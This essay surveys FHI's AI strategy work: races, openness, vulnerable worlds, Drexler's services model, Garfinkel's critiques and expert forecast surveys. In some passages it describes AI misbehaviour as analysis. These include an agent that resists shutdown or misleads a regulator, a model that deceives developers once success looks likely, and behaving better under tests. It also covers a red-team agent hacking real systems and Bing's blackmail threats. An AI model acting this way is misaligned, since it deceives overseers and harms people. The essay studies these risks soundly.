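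Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a *principle of conformity* as a remedy. People in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They might share their evidence, obey an existing law or hold a majority vote. In the example of the five laboratories, a vote would approve publication only if at least three laboratories made the same mistake, which has a probability of about 1%. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the risk from 41% to 10%. A vote would help much less if the laboratories all relied on the same faulty evidence.

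People who cannot communicate can still allow for the curse if each asks how good the act would probably be if everyone else had decided against it. In one of the paper's models, a person should act only if the estimated benefit is more than 0.54 times the typical error when two people could act, and more than 1 times the typical error when four could. The curse therefore affects people who take their own estimate at face value, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, criticizes the common belief that it affects all agents.

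A serious objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Suppose a leak would do good, but each of five officials has only a 30% chance of realizing it. The chance of a leak is 83% if they act separately and 16% if they follow a majority vote.

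Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their principle, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They replied that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that an imagined vote could include the public as well as the officials. They also argued that past societies may have been much too deferential, in which case the curse would have partly corrected this.

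That last reply is plausible, but it limits the principle. People need to know whether their field is already too cautious before they follow the principle. The three philosophers thought that modern science has little remaining bias against independent action, but they supported this with a general argument about how scientists win prestige, not with data.

### Openness in AI development

A laboratory cannot undo the publication of an AI method, and its decision to publish affects everyone else. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if developers were more open, by which he mainly meant releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published research at the time, and the newly founded OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

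He expected openness to be good in the short run. It lets more people use existing methods at little cost, although the gain would be small because so much was already public. In the long run, firms that cannot keep their ideas secret may invest less in research. They would still have some reasons to invest, since copying takes time and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concluded that one laboratory's decision to become more open would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of a general rule of openness was unclear.

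The long-run effects worried him more. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers can then work close to the frontier and the leader's advantage shrinks, which in the race model means that n rises and D falls.

Suppose making a system safe takes six more months after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place by doing it, perhaps to someone less careful. The leader faces the same problem if safety makes the system much slower. According to Bostrom, a large enough pool of competitors would probably contain at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

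Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that this was an advantage but doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Developers who shared their code might build systems with the same flaw, and many powerful actors would find it harder than a few to agree on limits.

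He therefore favoured partial openness, in which developers would share safety techniques and be open about their goals and plans. He also thought outside researchers should be able to work on a system's safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about performance, which they can test constantly. Later researchers developed this kind of limited access under the name structured access. Openness about capabilities was a harder case, since it would help society prepare but might intensify the race.

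A laboratory could also publish freely at first and stop when its work became dangerous. Early openness would have little downside, because the information would probably spread anyway before the final stage. But this policy would not reassure people who fear a monopoly, since the laboratory could stop sharing when sharing mattered most.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many feared a few people would gain the power to decide an advanced AI's values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has defended open systems more broadly. In a statement reproduced by the Georgetown research centre CSET, he says that proprietary AI controlling what people see and read is a greater short-term danger than the misuse of open models. He is responding to fears about misuse and does not address Bostrom's argument that openness leaves the leading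 developer less time for safety.

Much of today's debate concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bostrom's argument applies to them if they stay close behind the best closed models. For example, if they were three months behind when developers reached superintelligence, an open-weight model could overtake a leading developer that spent six months on safety.

The leader would have more time than this if it had a stronger, unreleased model. Publishing a model's weights also reveals less than the full openness Bostrom had in mind, since it lets others run and adapt the model without showing them how to train the next one. And a leader's closest rival may be another company with a closed model, in which case ending open releases would not give the leader time to pause.

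### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extended his concern from AI to technology in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thought humanity had avoided a black one more through luck than care.

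Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom set the threshold for devastation below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

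He distinguished four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause or risk mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many actors gain from small harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times more severe than the real one |
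| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Bostrom points out in a note citing the race model that a race to superintelligence could be a case of Type 2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take a bigger risk.

He considered stopping technological progress altogether, but thought this was unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing down particular dangerous technologies could help for a time. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization would do little against Type 1. If the number of attackers needed were equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one and a million, halving the number of potential attackers would prevent disaster in only about 5% of cases.

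He examined two general solutions, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the first, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculated that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

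Preventing a Type 2a disaster would require an institution that could stop states from using the technology or racing to build it, whether through agreement or through the dominance of one superpower. Surveillance of citizens would not prevent such a disaster, because the danger comes from states or other powerful actors. Bostrom was not confident that the necessary institution would appear in time, since decades of fear of nuclear war had produced only limited disarmament.

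In his response, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that nobody had shown him data indicating that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that policies designed for very unlikely but extreme cases would be bad, just as hard cases can lead judges to make bad law.

Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. His argument about timing answers part of Hanson's objection. A discovery could become dangerous within days, while a surveillance system or a treaty would take years to set up, so waiting for clear evidence might mean acting too late. But this argument applies to almost any imaginable danger, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely a black ball is, which is needed to judge how much freedom would be worth giving up.

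A world government with total surveillance might also become a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. That would be an existential catastrophe, whereas many of the disasters the government prevented would not be. If such a system carried a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, it would have to reduce other existential risk by more than 5 percentage points to lower the total.

Bostrom acknowledged the risk of tyranny and gave no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He suggested that a system built in calm times with good safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve its use, might be less dangerous than one built in a panic after an attack. His point about timing is reasonable, but the safeguards would have to survive every later government. He also listed more modest measures, such as closer oversight of biological laboratories, that would reduce some of the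 risk without monitoring everyone.

### From strategy to policy

The papers on races and vulnerable worlds concern dangers that a good policy should avoid. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn tried to say what such a policy should achieve. They revised the paper until 2018, and it appeared in a book in 2020. Dafoe and Flynn belonged to FHI's new Governance of AI Program.

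The three researchers asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's existing views about what governments should aim for, without trying to settle the disagreements between those views. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a set of arrows that gives a direction at every point. A socialist and a libertarian start from different points, but the same new circumstances may give both reason to move in the same direction.

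The result was a list of twelve desiderata, or desirable features, under four headings.

| Heading | Desirable features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress; AI safety; drastic measures to stabilize the world if they become necessary; little disruption |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone; at least a small share of resources for a wide range of values; continuity |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
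| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptable rules |

The argument for sharing the benefits with everyone is that everyone would share the risk. A badly controlled superintelligence would endanger even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she also gain if things go well.

Bostrom and colleagues argued that great wealth would make generosity cheap. They calculated that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. For an extremely rich state, giving 0.1% rather than nothing would matter far more than giving 1% rather than 0.1%. They therefore argued that policy should above all ensure that generosity does not fall to zero. They called this minimum *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the usual mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

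Other items concern familiar principles that might stop working. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election. If an AI could persuade almost anyone to accept almost anything, a person's consent would no longer show that a deal was fair. Society might then count consent as valid only if the person had their own AI adviser.

Some of the features conflict. Fast progress leaves less time for safety work, and drastic stabilizing measures might require a single world authority or a developer with a decisive strategic advantage, although avoiding concentrated power is also on the list. The paper does not rank the features or say how much of one to give up for another, so two governments could accept the whole list and still choose opposite policies.

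In *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader wrote that the paper's purpose was unclear and that they could not tell what share of the important considerations it covered. The reader guessed that Bostrom was preparing to start a policy group headed by Dafoe. An impact case for this research in REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, lists the paper among its underlying publications, along with *Superintelligence* and the openness paper.

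Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to later research, expecting that each would have to suit the resources and political limits of a particular government, company or other organization.

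## Objections to the Superintelligence argument from inside the institute, 2018–2021

Most of FHI's papers on races and policy started from the danger described in *Superintelligence*, but some of Bostrom's colleagues doubted the argument behind it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI need not be an agent with its own goals. Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance and later led GovAI, thought the book's central argument had serious gaps. Both still considered the risks from AI serious.

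Opinion within the institute varied widely. In a 2020 online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. Toby Ord, another FHI researcher, had put it at about 10%. One participant wrote that FHI had "an arguably extreme spread of views", and recalled sharing an office for months with people whose views seemed badly wrong without ever discussing those views.

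### Drexler's services model

FHI published Drexler's book-length argument, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), as a technical report, with a note that the views were not necessarily the institute's. Drexler began with how people make and use AI. Researchers develop systems, which he called services, and customers use them for particular tasks such as translation or image recognition.

AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI research too. Research then speeds up and produces more services, including the service of developing new ones. Drexler called the eventual result *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. Together the services could do anything a general superintelligence could do, although no single service would need to be an agent with broad goals. In a January talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*,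 Drexler (2019) said the model was mostly a description of AI development and partly a recommendation.

Suppose a company wants a drug for malaria. If it uses services, one system proposes molecules and another predicts which are toxic. Each returns its answer and stops, and the company's staff decide what to do next. The company could instead give a single agent a budget and the goal of getting an effective drug to patients within five years. The agent would choose the molecules, hire laboratories and deal with regulators. It would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, to obtain more money, and perhaps to mislead a regulator about to delay the drug. The system that predicts toxicity has no such reasons, since nothing that happens after it answers affects how well it did its job.

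Drexler accepted Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and used it to argue against the idea that intelligent systems will tend to seek power. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent system can have a small goal that it achieves in a few seconds. A translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to translate well, but it would still only turn one text into another.

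Bostrom had argued that even a modest goal could be dangerous, because a system told to make 32 paperclips might go on counting them forever. Drexler's translation system avoids this problem if developers reward efficiency as well as quality, because every extra check then lowers its reward. They would have to set the reward correctly for each service, which is easier for translation than for a task that takes months.

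The services model still allows an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's fastest takeoffs depend on a system that makes most of its own improvements, whereas in Drexler's model the improvement comes from the research process as a whole. His examples from 2017 include programs that searched for better neural network designs. People still chose what the programs searched through, but they could test their ideas faster. None of these programs had to rewrite itself or have a goal beyond its search.

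Drexler also thought that the basic research in this process, such as the search for better algorithms, could run quickly with little human guidance. Systems for use in the outside world would need much more guidance, but customers would want to give it anyway to get a useful product. An agent that could rewrite itself would probably arrive only after superintelligent services existed, and some of those services could help contain it. He also saw little reason to build such an agent, since a company with the necessary technology could more easily provide the same benefits through services.

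Drexler listed several risks that would remain. People could use the services to build dangerous agents or to do harm directly. Companies could sell addictive products, and competition might favour systems whose messages were appealing rather than true. He also thought a collection of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that researchers needed to study how to prevent this.

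### Garfinkel's criticisms

Garfinkel first became interested in AI through *Superintelligence*. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that he examined the book's argument closely partly for that reason, and partly because it was still the most detailed argument available and had persuaded many people to change careers.

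Garfinkel's first public criticisms came in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He began by questioning the step from "AI will change the world" to "we should work on AI". The steam engine changed the world too, but an Englishman in 1780 could probably have done little to improve the outcome of the industrial revolution centuries later. The step depends on whether people can influence the result in a lasting and predictable way.

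In the scenario from *Superintelligence*, one system suddenly leaps ahead of all others and causes a catastrophe by accident. Garfinkel doubted that such a leap was likely. If progress is gradual, developers will build many systems of intermediate ability over several years and have many chances to notice that their methods are faulty.

In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated two claims that people often treated as one: that human-level AI will appear abruptly (*sudden emergence*), and that AI will improve enormously soon after reaching that level (*explosive aftermath*). AI could take decades to reach human level and then improve explosively, so gradual progress up to that point is weak evidence about what follows. Garfinkel considered sudden emergence the less likely of the two.

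Garfinkel also objected to the order of events in the scenario, where developers first build a highly capable system and then give it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually specify a goal or give feedback from the start, and the system becomes more capable as it learns. His example was a house-cleaning robot trained only to minimize dust. The mistake would be obvious before the robot became capable enough to be dangerous.

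He also thought that human preferences need not be especially hard to learn just because nobody can state them precisely. Machines learn to recognize faces from examples, even though nobody can state precisely how to do that either.

His remaining complaint was that the arguments relied on vague concepts such as optimization power, general intelligence and goals. Bostrom's formula for takeoff divides optimization power by recalcitrance, but nobody has a unit for measuring either. "Optimization" can also mean either that developers adjust a system until it scores well on some task or that the system itself searches for actions that will achieve a goal, and the first need not lead to the second. In Drexler's view, the more strongly developers optimize a translation system for its task, the less it will do anything else.

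Garfinkel thought none of these objections was decisive. He still recommended work on AI safety and governance, which he thought fewer than a hundred people were doing with very long-term effects in mind. Few qualified sceptics had examined the arguments in detail. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”* agreed, and explained that critics such as the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth a long reply.

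### Replies to the two critics

Critics of Drexler argued that companies would want agents even if services were safer. In the malaria example, staff have to read each result and start the next system. A rival whose agent does this by itself may finish months earlier. In the 2020 question session, one participant made a more general argument to Garfinkel that replacing the people who coordinate a set of narrow systems with something faster and more intelligent would make the whole set more effective. Garfinkel found this plausible but could also imagine a system that was good at managing other systems and at little else.

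Drexler said that human guidance is part of what makes a service useful. That is true when customers have to work out what they want, but guidance is more of a burden when the goal is easy to state and speed is valuable, as in making money or winning a conflict. A badly controlled agent could also do a great deal of harm in these cases. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), whose author had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important but expressed doubt about many of his conclusions.

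Developers might also produce agents unintentionally. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that pressure for better performance, wider abilities and more autonomy favours systems that preserve themselves and increase their own capabilities, because doing so gives them more ways to succeed.

Gradual progress does not necessarily remove the danger that Garfinkel described. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* sets out, and then criticizes, a version of the argument in which AI systems gain control of the future slowly, without any single system having to leap ahead. In this version, their greater intelligence lets them acquire more power and resources than people.

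A system's behaviour can also change suddenly while its capability improves gradually. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Google's Safety Plan*, about a later safety plan that relied on gradual progress. Suppose that a system benefits from deceiving its developers only if its chance of success is above 50%, and that successive versions have chances of 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. Only the fourth version has a reason to deceive anyone, so tests on the first three would find nothing wrong.

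Garfinkel answered that some systems would try too early and fail. In the question session, he named two conditions for an accidental catastrophe, both of which he thought unlikely. Training methods that looked promising would have to produce murderous systems, and the problem would have to go unnoticed until one of those systems could kill everyone.

For illustration, if a method had a 10% chance of producing deceptive systems and there were an independent 10% chance of missing the problem, the combined chance would be 1%. But a method that produced deceptive systems would make its own faults harder to notice. If that raised the chance of missing the problem to 50%, the combined chance would be 5%.

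Another participant pointed out that a close connection between capability and goals could be a problem, because developers might know exactly which goals they wanted and still be unable to build a capable system that had them. Garfinkel replied that nobody would have a reason to deploy a system they knew would kill them, except perhaps a state seeking a doomsday weapon or a group that wanted to destroy the world. This reply assumes that developers would know the system was deadly. In the race models, developers may also accept a known risk if they fear that a rival will win.

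By 2020 many safety researchers relied on a different argument, which Garfinkel admitted his criticisms did not settle. They argued that training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, which they called *mesa-optimization*. Natural selection, similarly, favoured whatever spread human genes, yet it produced people who want many other things and who use contraception. The argument answers part of the complaint about vague language, because it explains how optimization by developers could lead to optimization by the system. However, nobody had yet worked it out in as much detail as Bostrom had worked out his, and it was unclear whether such systems would appear in practice.

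### Comparison with the systems of 2025 and 2026

Drexler was largely right about how AI would speed up AI research. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the leading companies' code and did a growing share of their research. Whole organisations improved AI by training one model after another, and no single system was rewriting itself without human involvement. He was also right that broad knowledge of the world would make systems better at narrow tasks.

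Drexler expected general ability to come from combining many specialized systems, which has mostly proved wrong. A single general model can now translate, write software and help to design experiments. In 2023, Drexler concluded that his overall model still fitted reality quite well, but that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

Demand for agents turned out to be strong. Companies now use general models as agents, working alone or in large teams, for software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Drexler expected services to include agents with limited tasks, so this does not directly refute him. No one has yet tested his claim that nobody would gain much from a self-rewriting agent with open-ended goals, or his prediction that competition would give organisations little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI.

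An AI system given a limited task can still act outside its limits and do serious damage, even if the task ends the same day. This possibility weakens Drexler's case for bounded tasks. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a practice network and tell it that everything it can reach is simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the agent ignored evidence of the mistake, it could break into a real company's systems. The accident would not fit Bostrom's scenario, because the agent would not need a long-term goal or a desire for power to cause it.

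Garfinkel's expectation of gradual progress has held so far. Several companies have released a long series of improving models, and none has moved far ahead of all its rivals. No one yet knows whether explosive progress will follow human-level AI.

Garfinkel was also right that warning signs would come before a catastrophe. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in 2023, threatened users with blackmail, an example he later used.

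But developers can only act on the signs they see. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Garfinkel's second condition, that nobody notices the problem in time, would then be more likely to hold.

His argument about learning human preferences has held up only partly. Current models can discuss human values in detail, but this does not ensure that they act on those values. In one exchange, the Bing chatbot wrote that its rules were more important than not harming the user.

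Garfinkel has since revised his account of how capability and goals develop. *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, his later presentation for GovAI, describes training in two steps. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and cannot reliably predict which abilities will result. They then adjust its behaviour with repeated feedback. This is closer to the sequence he criticized in 2018, although developers still repeat the process with each new model and can learn from earlier mistakes. He also mentions speculative arguments that misbehaviour could lessen at first and later become more severe and harder to detect.

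### Many developers and gradual change

If one project were about to get far ahead of all others, governance would mainly have to influence that project. Garfinkel agreed in 2020 that anyone who shaped the system it built could have an enormous effect on the future. If progress is gradual and there are many developers, people have more time to learn from failures, but each group has less influence, and rules have to cover every developer whose system could do serious harm. Garfinkel did not expect many badly designed systems to restrain one another, just as endangered gorillas can't rely on wars between humans to protect them.

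His GovAI presentation reflects this view in a fictional disaster set in 2035. A company tests a powerful agent by running vast numbers of copies with internet access. It believes it has removed the agent's dangerous abilities, but they are only dormant, and some copies begin to use them. The agent is far ahead of anything previously in use, partly because cautious companies have been holding back their systems. The public may therefore encounter the technology in sudden steps even if it advances gradually.

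Garfinkel proposes remedies such as tests for dangerous abilities, licences for high-risk systems, better ways to shut systems down and international limits on access to computer chips. He argues that even imperfect measures are worthwhile if they lower the peak risk or shorten the dangerous period. A safety standard without strict enforcement might do little against one reckless project with a decisive lead, but it could improve the behaviour of many ordinary companies.

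It is less clear that Drexler's and Garfinkel's objections caused this change of emphasis. Garfinkel recalled that between 2017 and 2020 effective altruists had become less inclined to expect sudden progress, and he partly credited a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Another participant in the question session remembered people discussing alternatives to Bostrom's account by the summer of 2017, and thought that newcomers had brought different views while few established researchers had changed their minds. FHI had modelled races between several developers since 2013, and its Governance of AI Program was under way before either critic published.

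## The Governance of AI Program and its empirical studies, 2017–2020

FHI's work on AI governance began partly at Yale, where Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war and peace, started the Global Politics of AI Research Group in 2016. Dafoe was also a research associate at FHI, and in 2017 he joined the institute and set up the Governance of AI Program. In 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which describes itself as the successor to both groups. GovAI remained part of FHI until 2021.

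The program's early members included Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Carrick Flynn and Baobao Zhang, a political scientist from Yale. Flynn had a Yale law degree. Bostrom recalls in Sandberg's history of FHI that Flynn came as a volunteer and at first did the lowest-level office tasks. The team eventually became FHI's largest.

### Why technical safety might not be enough

A method for building safe AI helps only if developers use it, and in FHI's model of an AI race, teams skip precautions they know how to take.

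*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), the program's research agenda, described four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Rulers could use lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove. Great powers could stumble into nuclear war if AI gave one of them an advantage in striking first or made a crisis escalate faster than people could manage. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values. Finally, competition could force people to keep giving up things they value in order not to fall behind.

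A complete technical solution would remove only the danger from AI systems with the wrong goals. Even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, a dictator's systems would serve the dictator, and two nuclear powers could still fear each other's first strike.

Dafoe treated all these dangers as externalities, harms to people other than those who cause them. A company that releases a risky system keeps the profit, but most of the people it endangers are neither its customers nor its shareholders. It therefore has less reason to be careful than everyone else would like. The same is true of a country racing ahead of its rivals.

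He thought that building the right institutions was plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. This is a strong claim, because if nobody can work out how to control a superhuman system, institutions can prevent disaster only by stopping everyone from building one.

Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, hacking or AI research itself within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory does not know which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Governments and rival companies may soon learn of the laboratory's conclusion. Dafoe described AI governance as preparation for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

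### The research agenda of 2018

Dafoe finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and version 1.0 in August 2018. He divided the field into three parts and compared them to the work of building a new city.

| Division | In the building of a city | A question from the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Could outsiders tell whether an AI system is safe? |
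| AI politics | Conflicts between developers, residents and businesses | When is a state likely to take control of AI research? |
| Ideal governance | A master plan, with laws and norms | What would rivals cooperate to build if they could? |

Most practical problems involve all three. Suppose two countries consider a treaty to stop racing each other. Designing terms that would leave both better off is a question of ideal governance. The treaty will hold only if inspectors can detect cheating without learning the other side's secrets, which depends on the technology. Whether a government that expects to win the race will sign depends on politics. Dafoe also saw a reason to study ideals early, since powerful actors may accept good principles more readily while the stakes are still fairly low.

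The agenda begins with the question of whether progress will be sudden and broad. If most of the important capabilities arrived together, research on the order of their arrival would be largely wasted. In one of Dafoe's explanations of how this could happen, progress depends on several inputs and the scarcest one sets the limit:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If an advance in AI requires algorithms, data and computing power, a missing algorithm can block it even when there is already enough data and computing power. Progress then jumps as soon as researchers find the algorithm. Dafoe called the unused data and computers an *overhang*. This is one way that human-level AI could emerge suddenly, which Garfinkel considered unlikely.

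The scheme changed over time. While still at Yale, Dafoe gave a talk titled *Governing the AI Revolution* at CISAC, a Stanford security centre. In its abstract, the third part is called simply "AI governance". By the time of a later talk, Dafoe (2019) had added a fourth part, policy, for translating long-term goals into near-term action.

Dafoe warned that the agenda was neither short nor complete and did not tell researchers what to work on first. He advised them to apply much the same criteria as FHI did, consider their own skills, or start with whatever interested them most. This suited newcomers to a field with few established topics, but it gave little help to a funder who could afford only a few projects. In accounts of their own institution's work, GovAI credits the agenda with helping to define the field, and Sandberg writes that in 2017 the field gained "a name, a plan, and a home".

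### What AI researchers expected

One study that Dafoe later listed under the technical landscape predated the program. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace, of FHI and the forecasting group AI Impacts, worked with Dafoe, Zhang, John Salvatier and Owain Evans to survey machine-learning researchers. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied.

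*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* defines *high-level machine intelligence* as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Müller and Bostrom had asked only about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, so one would expect the new survey to give later dates.

Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. The average reached a 10% chance after nine years and a 50% chance after 45 years, in 2061.

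A date calculated in this way may not represent anyone's opinion. Suppose half the respondents were certain that the machines would arrive within 20 years, and the other half that they would take more than 100. The averaged curve would stay at 50% for the 80 years in between, and a slight change of opinion could move the headline date by decades. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

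The wording of the question had a large effect. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. For those asked about every occupation, the figure was 122 years. Yet a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks.

Half of the questions asked for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and half asked for its probability by a given year. Although both describe the same probability curve, people who named years expected high-level machine intelligence about 29% sooner than people who named probabilities, according to the paper's regression.

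Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

The median respondent gave a 20% chance that its long-run effects would be extremely good and a 5% chance that they would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Among respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted it to give less.

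Only 21% of those invited replied, so respondents may have been unrepresentative. The researchers left the topic out of their invitation to avoid attracting people with strong views. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents forecast, so these differences probably had little effect on the results. The researchers could not tell from this comparison whether the two groups held different opinions about AI.

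### The later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger survey from the autumn of 2023. It drew 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, or 15% of those contacted. Another round had taken place in 2022.

| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
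| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates gave an earlier date than the combined 2022 result, so wording alone does not explain the change. The gap between the two formats remained in 2023, when people who named years put the 50% date 17 years away and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away.

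The answers about danger were also inconsistent. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group's median estimate was a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause that outcome. The same inconsistency had appeared in 2022.

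These figures are therefore poor estimates of the risk, but better evidence of what AI researchers are willing to take seriously. Across four differently worded questions in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the concern extended beyond places like FHI.

The most recent figures come from a different group of experts, which includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work, but a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

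The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast for the year of that agreement, if it happened, was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. That is no earlier than the 2023 forecast, although the groups and definitions differ too much for a close comparison.

Another question from the same survey suggests that the experts may have been too cautious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's work. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

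### What AI has done since

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The forecasts of 2024 for translation and 2026 for high-school essays were roughly right or somewhat too late.

The forecasts for mathematics were far too late. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and 43 years to routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

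Forecasters have disagreed widely about problems of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in a 2025 survey a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about at least some physical work. They gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. In 2023, researchers still saw this as a future achievement, which they expected within ten years. Errors in both directions suggest that respondents misjudged which tasks are hard for machines, as well as how fast the field was moving.

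They also expected AI research to be one of the last jobs machines could take over completely, in 80 to 124 years depending on where the respondent had studied. AI already does much of this work, though not all of it. This forecast matters more for governance than most of the others, because AI that improves AI could bring a fast takeoff.

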